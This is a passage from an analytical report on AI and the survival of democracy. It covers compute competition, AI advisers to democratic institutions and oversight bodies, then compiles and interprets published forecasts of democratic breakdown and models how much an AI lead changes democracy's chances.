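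The United States doesn't currently have to make this trade. By Parrack's figures, one leading American laboratory could match the research compute of a large Chinese project. That could change if China obtained many more chips, or if its laboratories pooled their compute while American ones slowed down. A temporary merger of American laboratories might then be tempting, but the people running it would have to give up an extraordinary amount of power when it ended.

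Speed could be a bigger problem than compute. Davidson told Gultasli that technological progress and political crises might one day move ten times as fast. Taking one day to make a government decision would then be as harmful as a ten-day delay is now. One response is to let a trusted leader decide alone, which he considers extremely dangerous. He would rather use AI throughout democratic institutions to gather information, advise lawmakers and negotiate with other governments. Two countries' AI systems could explore thousands of possible agreements in a day and leave the final decision to people.

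AI advisers would help a democracy only if they served the institutions that used them. If one company or the president's office controlled every adviser, lawmakers might decide quickly without noticing that the advice favoured someone else. Parliaments, courts and opposition parties would need AI that the government couldn't secretly alter.

Enow thinks democracies can move faster without giving up oversight. She points to the European Union, which sets requirements for each risk category in advance, so agencies can start using low-risk systems quickly. Lawmakers could also specify the results an AI system must achieve instead of regulating how its developers build it. Permanent expert bodies could make quick technical decisions within limits set by elected representatives, subject to later audits. Temporary rules would let governments try a new system before making permanent laws about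 it.

Oversight can also prevent harmful mistakes. Enow says false positives from China's Covid-tracking apps trapped millions of people in lockdowns with no effective way to challenge the results. But the six systems show that an oversight process alone isn't enough. Amsterdam could justify abandoning SlimmeCheck because it had evidence of how the system performed. Sania and colleagues want governments to set minimum standards before testing a system, and to limit how agencies share data and how long they keep it.

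Enow writes mostly about how governments use AI, and her approach would be harder to apply to the development of the most powerful models. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance what the president could order in an emergency and when those powers would expire. An expert body would need its own technical staff and access to unreleased models to make good decisions within days. It would also need the legal power to refuse both presidents and companies. Congress would have to create such a body, but Davidson notes that Congress has so far been largely unable to pass meaningful AI regulation.

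## How likely is democracy to survive, according to those who have put numbers on it?

Many people think AI could end democracy, but few have said how likely that is. The published estimates also cover different outcomes, from how many large economies will be authoritarian in 2040 to how many people will live under democracy in a thousand years. None compares a future in which democracies lead in AI with one in which China leads.

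### A panel of AI experts

The most relevant estimate comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events months or a few years ahead. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included a question on how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. China and Russia already are authoritarian. The other eight economies are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada.

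The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay at about two when they made no assumption about AI. The experts also considered a scenario in which AI progresses so rapidly that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In that scenario, the median expert saw about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian, and a 5 percent chance that at least three would.

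The percentages are probably round because of how the institute asked the question. Forecasting surveys often fix a percentage and ask for the number that matches it, such as the number of authoritarian states that an expert thinks has a 25 percent chance of being reached or exceeded. An expert who put the chance of four or more at 30 percent and one who put it at 45 percent would both answer "four". If the institute used this method, 25 percent is closer to a minimum than to a precise estimate.

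A simple calculation shows what the figures imply for a single country. Suppose each of the eight democracies has the same chance $q$ of becoming authoritarian by 2040, and that their fates are independent. The chance that at least two do so is

$$1 - (1-q)^8 - 8q(1-q)^7$$

This equals 25 percent when $q$ is about 12 percent. The chance that at least three fall is then 6 percent, close to the experts' 5 percent. The chance that at least one falls is 64 percent, although it would be lower if democracies tended to fall together. The panel's answer therefore implies that each large democracy would probably survive, even with extremely capable AI.

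According to *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that presented the panel, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. This figure isn't quite the probability of rapid progress, because an expert could give that answer while being sure that AI will end up somewhere between two scenarios and that the panel will disagree about which is closer. The institute first reported the figure as an ordinary probability and corrected the wording after a reader objected.

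If we use 23 percent as a rough probability anyway, the rapid scenario adds about six percentage points to the overall chance that two large democracies fall. This fits the panel's unconditional forecast of little change. The experts can expect democracy to hold up and also think, without contradiction, that rapid AI progress would seriously endanger it.

### What the panel counts as authoritarian

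The panel used the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company. According to Wikipedia's *Democracy Index*, the EIU scores each country out of ten using 60 questions, most of which experts answer. It calls countries that score four or less authoritarian and those just above that "hybrid regimes".

This is a strict test. V-Dem, whose classifications this report uses, stopped counting Turkey and Hungary as democracies after elected leaders weakened their courts and media. But the EIU has called Turkey a hybrid regime and Hungary a flawed democracy, so neither would have added to the panel's total. A large democracy could stop holding fair elections in the same way and not be counted either.

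Whether India counts as a democracy depends on the index. The EIU calls it a democracy, but V-Dem has classified it as an electoral autocracy for several years. By V-Dem's classification, three of the ten largest economies are already authoritarian.

The total could also change without any democracy failing. If the question covers whichever economies are largest in 2040, a fast-growing autocracy could replace a democracy in the top ten.

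### Political scientists on the United States

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, regularly surveys others in the field about the health of American democracy. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports the group's July 2026 survey, which 568 political scientists answered. They chose which of four descriptions best fit the United States at the time and estimated the chance that each would fit it best in 2032.

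| Description | Experts who chose it for 2026 | Average probability for 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on power | 3% | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 55% | 41% |
| Unfair elections, weak checks | 41% | 27% |
| Leaders whom voters can't remove, no real checks | 1% | 8% |

The experts saw a 35 percent chance that the United States would lack free and fair elections in 2032, and 42 percent of them thought it already lacked them. On average they expected a modest recovery, with a small chance of something much worse.

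Much of the uncertainty is about who becomes the next president. In July, the experts rated American democracy at 60 out of 100. They expected the rating to rise by 2032 to 72 if a Democrat won in 2028, or to 67 if a Republican won without Donald Trump's endorsement, but to fall to 49 if a Republican won with it. The survey didn't ask about AI, so these forecasts include its effects only if individual experts considered them.

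Bright Line Watch acknowledges that these experts have tended to be too pessimistic. Its paper *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares their earlier predictions with what happened, using mean squared error, where lower is better. If an expert gives an event a probability of 0.8 and it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.64. Always guessing 50 percent gives an average of 0.25. The most accurate subfield of political science scored a little under 0.2. The most pessimistic respondents, who worked in smaller subfields or outside political science, did barely better than guessing.

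The true chance that the United States lacks fair elections in 2032 may therefore be lower than 35 percent. But the group mostly tested predictions of particular events, such as a politician refusing to concede. Experts could be too pessimistic about those events and still be right about the general direction.

### Forecasts for the whole world

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance that most Western democracies would stop being democratic by 2034 at 6 percent (*Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic*). A user set up the market to test a blogger's claim that most of these countries would quite likely become fascist dictatorships within a decade. The 6 percent figure may be too high, because a trader who thinks the real chance is 1 percent would have to wait until 2034 for a small profit, and so has little reason to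 bet the price down.

Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, has the only forecast that directly combines democracy with AGI. *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (will_aldred, 2024) asked users for a percentage, and the typical answer among the 36 who responded was 13 percent. This is an estimate of how much democracy there will be, not the probability that democracy survives.

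The figure is more likely the share of the world's population that would live in liberal democracies. In 2023 that share was also 13 percent, or about 1.05 billion people. If that reading is right, the typical forecaster expected AGI to make no difference to the share. The question comes from Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series that assumes AGI hasn't caused human extinction.

In Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021), 29 users forecast that 52.5 percent of people would live in a democracy in 2040. V-Dem's current figure is 26 percent. The forecasters probably had a looser definition in mind, such as the EIU's, under which India's 1.4 billion people live in a democracy, and weren't expecting the share to double.

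Metaculus users also forecast the United States' EIU score for 2040. Their median estimate was 7.08, and they gave a 50% chance of a score between 6.26 and 7.68. That whole range is far above 4, the score at which the EIU would classify the country as authoritarian.

### Estimates for the next thousand years

Ben Garfinkel, who argues that automation would remove elites' reasons to share power, sees "something like a 4-in-5 chance" that a substantially smaller share of people will live under a proper democracy in a thousand years than today. He counts a system as a proper democracy if elections at least indirectly choose the most important leaders, a large part of the population can vote, and votes count more or less equally.

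Garfinkel's estimate assumes that at least a million people will still exist and will largely govern themselves, so it excludes futures in which AI has killed everyone or taken control. If, purely as an example, that condition had a 50 percent chance of being met, the chance that people will govern themselves and have roughly as much democracy as now would be 10 percent.

Garfinkel has since said that readers shouldn't take his 80 percent figure too seriously. One reader suggested staying closer to 50 percent until someone counts how often two-century-old trends reverse. That seems sensible, because Garfinkel's economic argument gives a reason to expect democracy to decline but little reason to choose 80 percent over 60.

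Other long-range estimates are about totalitarianism, which is much worse than the loss of democracy. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses "a highly simplified calculation" to estimate a chance below 1 percent that a totalitarian regime will control the whole world for an extremely long time. *David Althaus's Shortform* reports the article's figure as about 1 in 30,000, which is about 300 times smaller than 1 percent.

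Althaus thinks the danger is considerably greater, though he counts any totalitarian regime that controls a non-trivial part of humanity's future. Stephen Clare, who wrote the article, expects other countries to resist a rising totalitarian superpower because it would be bad for all of them. That is a good reason to expect resistance, but whether they succeed depends on how far ahead the superpower is.

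In a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a higher estimate, a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He would lower this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries never fell, and raise it to 25 percent if a single government came to rule the world. Most of his worry is therefore about world government, which few people expect soon.

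### The estimates side by side

The table gives probabilities except in the two rows about shares of the population.

| Event | By when | Condition | Estimate | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of eight large democracies become authoritarian | 2040 | rapid AI progress by 2030 | about 25% | median of an expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute |
| At least three do | 2040 | rapid AI progress by 2030 | 5% | median of an expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute |
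| The United States lacks free and fair elections | 2032 | none | 35% | average of 568 political scientists | Bright Line Watch |
| Most Western democracies stop being democratic | 2034 | none | 6% | play-money market | Manifold |
| Share of people in liberal democracies (probable meaning) | five years after AGI | no human extinction | 13% of people | 36 online forecasters | will_aldred |
| Share of people in democracies | 2040 | none | 52.5% of people | 29 online forecasters | Metaculus |
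| A much smaller share of people live under democracy | in 1,000 years | at least a million people, largely governing themselves | about 80% | personal judgement | Garfinkel |
| A totalitarian world government that lasts 1,000 years | starts within 1,000 years | none | 5% | personal judgement | Caplan |
| Lasting global totalitarianism | no date | none | below 1% | simplified calculation | 80,000 Hours |

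The estimates are largely compatible. A person could believe that the United States has a one-in-three chance of unfair elections in 2032, that most Western democracies will survive until 2034, and that democracy will probably be rare in a thousand years.

Michael Dickens's *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* isn't in the table because it gives no number. One reader expected a messy contest that preserves more democratic structure than the title implies, but without numbers it is hard to tell how much the two disagree.

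The table also leaves out estimates of "doom", which usually means human extinction or the permanent loss of control to AI. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, for example, gave a 10 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. Democracies could survive such a catastrophe, as many survived the world wars, and democracy could also disappear without anyone dying. Adding the two kinds of estimate would count futures with both outcomes twice, and would wrongly treat futures in which democracy survives a catastrophe as ones in which it ends.

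This section omits Tom Davidson's best-known estimate for the same reason. He told Gultasli there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen within five years. He thinks an explosion would endanger democracy, but his estimate covers only the explosion itself.

### How often do democracies fail?

International Liberty Institute's *Democracy Erosion Study* (2026) cites V-Dem's count of 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in early 2026. About 74 percent of the world's people live in the autocracies. Some 3.4 billion live in countries that V-Dem considers to be moving towards autocracy, including the United States, Britain and seven members of the European Union.

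V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes the democratic gains since 1978 as "eradicated". EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) is more positive, with scores stabilising in 2025 after falling for eight years. The EIU also counts far fewer people as living under authoritarian rule: 36.5 percent of the world's population in 2010 and 39.4 percent in 2023, according to a list in Manifold's *Will 40% of world’s population or more live in authoritarian regimes*. Most of the difference from V-Dem's 74 percent comes from India and the hybrid regimes.

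Rich democracies once seemed almost certain to survive. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied the years from 1950 to 1990. They found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was $6,055 in 1985 prices (roughly $18,000 today). In their data, 32 democracies had spent a combined 736 years above that level, and none had broken down.

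There could have been some risk even though no breakdowns occurred. If the yearly risk had been above about 0.4 percent, at least one breakdown in 736 years would have been more than 95 percent likely. A risk of 0.4 percent a year adds up to about 5.5 percent over the 14 years to 2040. If each of the panel's eight democracies faced that risk, the chance of at least two breaking down by 2040 would be about 7 percent.

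| | Yearly risk for each country | Risk by 2040 for each country | Chance that at least two of eight fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk that fits the record of 1950 to 1990 | 0.4% | 5.5% | 7% |
| What the panel's answer implies if AI progress is rapid | 0.9% | 12% | 25% |

So the experts think rapid AI progress would make large democracies at least twice as fragile as rich democracies were after the Second World War. That isn't absurd, since AI could undermine the conditions that kept those democracies stable. But India is still poorer than Argentina was in 1975, which would justify a somewhat higher estimate of the risk even without AI.

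The survival record of richer democracies has also worsened since 1990. Thailand's income was around the Argentine level when its army seized power in 2006, and Turkey and Hungary were richer when V-Dem stopped classifying them as democracies. In Turkey and Hungary, elected leaders made it harder for anyone else to win. Przeworski and Limongi's data include few cases of this kind, so the data may be a poor guide to how a rich democracy would fail now.

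Estimates of what happens once a decline has started seem to conflict. Von Knebel's figure is that only about a fifth of declining democracies avoid a complete breakdown, while V-Dem researchers found that 73 percent of declines since the mid-1990s ended in a reversal. These can both be true, because a country can stop being a democracy and later recover. But past recoveries of this kind could be a poor guide to future ones, because a government that uses AI to automate its police and soldiers might be much harder to remove.

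### How far to trust the numbers

Experts disagree a lot, which a median doesn't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. One well-informed panel member's forecast could therefore be very different from the median.

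Forecasts also become less informative the further ahead they reach. In Metaculus' *How many people will be living in liberal democracies in the world*, the middle half of the forecasters' probability for 2025 ran from 978 million to 1.27 billion people. For the most distant year, it ran from 123 million to four billion, or from almost nobody to about half of today's world population. A narrower range would be hard to justify, but one this wide gives little help in choosing a policy.

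Even the Metaculus forecast for 2025 may have been badly wrong. In V-Dem's latest count, only about 600 million people live in liberal democracies. If Metaculus uses V-Dem's data, the result fell far below the expected range within about two years. These totals can jump because when experts reclassify a country, its whole population changes category. A forecast of how many people live under democracy therefore depends partly on how experts will classify a few large countries.

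The organiser of the post-AGI questions also warns, in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, that forecasters have less of a track record over such long periods, and that people should examine the forecasters' reasoning before giving the predictions much weight. With only 36 forecasters, one thoughtful argument might be more useful than the median forecast.

Narrower questions about the next year or two can at least show who forecasts well. The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index combines forecasts of specific events, such as a party keeping an opponent off the ballot. By July 2026, 11 of the 37 events it was tracking for 2025 and 2026 had happened, according to Bright Line Watch. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* reports that the forecast level for 2027 and 2028 fell from 47 percent in late 2025 to 39 percent. The main concern in the essay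 is that whoever picks the events can make one party look worse. The index also doesn't measure how many such events a democracy can survive.

The panel's 25 percent is the best available evidence on AI specifically. It suggests that well-informed people think rapid AI progress would substantially increase the danger to large democracies, but don't expect most of them to fall by 2040. The method can't show whether the right number is 10 or 40 percent. The thousand-year estimates are best read as statements of how worried their authors are.

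### What a lead in AI adds to democracy's chances

Nobody has published the numbers needed to work out how much democracy depends on who leads in AI, but a simple formula shows which ones matter. Let $p$ be the chance that democracies keep the lead. Let $a$ be the chance that democracy survives if they do, and $b$ the chance that it survives if they don't. The overall chance of survival is

$$S = p \cdot a + (1-p) \cdot b$$

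The inputs in the next table are illustrations, not estimates. The middle column has the inputs for someone who thinks democracies will probably keep the lead but could still fail at home. The last column has them for someone who expects a close contest and thinks a Chinese lead would nearly always end democracy.

| Change | Survival if $p$ = 0.8, $a$ = 0.7, $b$ = 0.4 | Survival if $p$ = 0.4, $a$ = 0.8, $b$ = 0.1 |
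|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Raise $p$ by 0.1 (a safer lead) | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Raise $a$ by 0.1 (safer democracy in the lead) | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Raise $b$ by 0.1 (safer democracy without the lead) | 0.66 | 0.44 |

In the middle column, protecting democracy at home does more than twice as much good as an equal improvement in the chance of leading. In the last column, the lead matters most. In general, raising $p$ helps more than raising $a$ by the same amount when

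$$a - b > p$$

If democracies have an 80 percent chance of keeping the lead, losing it would have to cut democracy's chances of survival by more than 80 percentage points for this to hold. America's large advantage in chips makes a high $p$ reasonable for the next few years, so the middle column is easier to defend. Someone who expects export controls to fail and self-improving AI to give the winner complete control could still reasonably prefer the last column.

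Some ten-point improvements may be harder to achieve than others, but the comparison treats them all as equally difficult. Tighter export controls might raise $p$ quickly, whereas nobody knows how to make a government safe from a leader with an obedient army of machines. The difference between $a$ and $b$ could also overstate the benefit of leading, because a democracy in political turmoil is more likely both to lose its lead and to fail for other reasons.

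Some policies change both $p$ and $a$. Using the middle column's inputs, suppose that merging America's AI laboratories raised $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 but made it easier for a president to seize power. The merger would do more harm than good if $a$ fell from 0.7 to below about 0.67. Slowing down lowers $p$ but raises $a$ by giving democracies time to build safeguards. If $p$ fell to 0.7, slowing down would still be worthwhile as long as $a$ rose above about 0.74.
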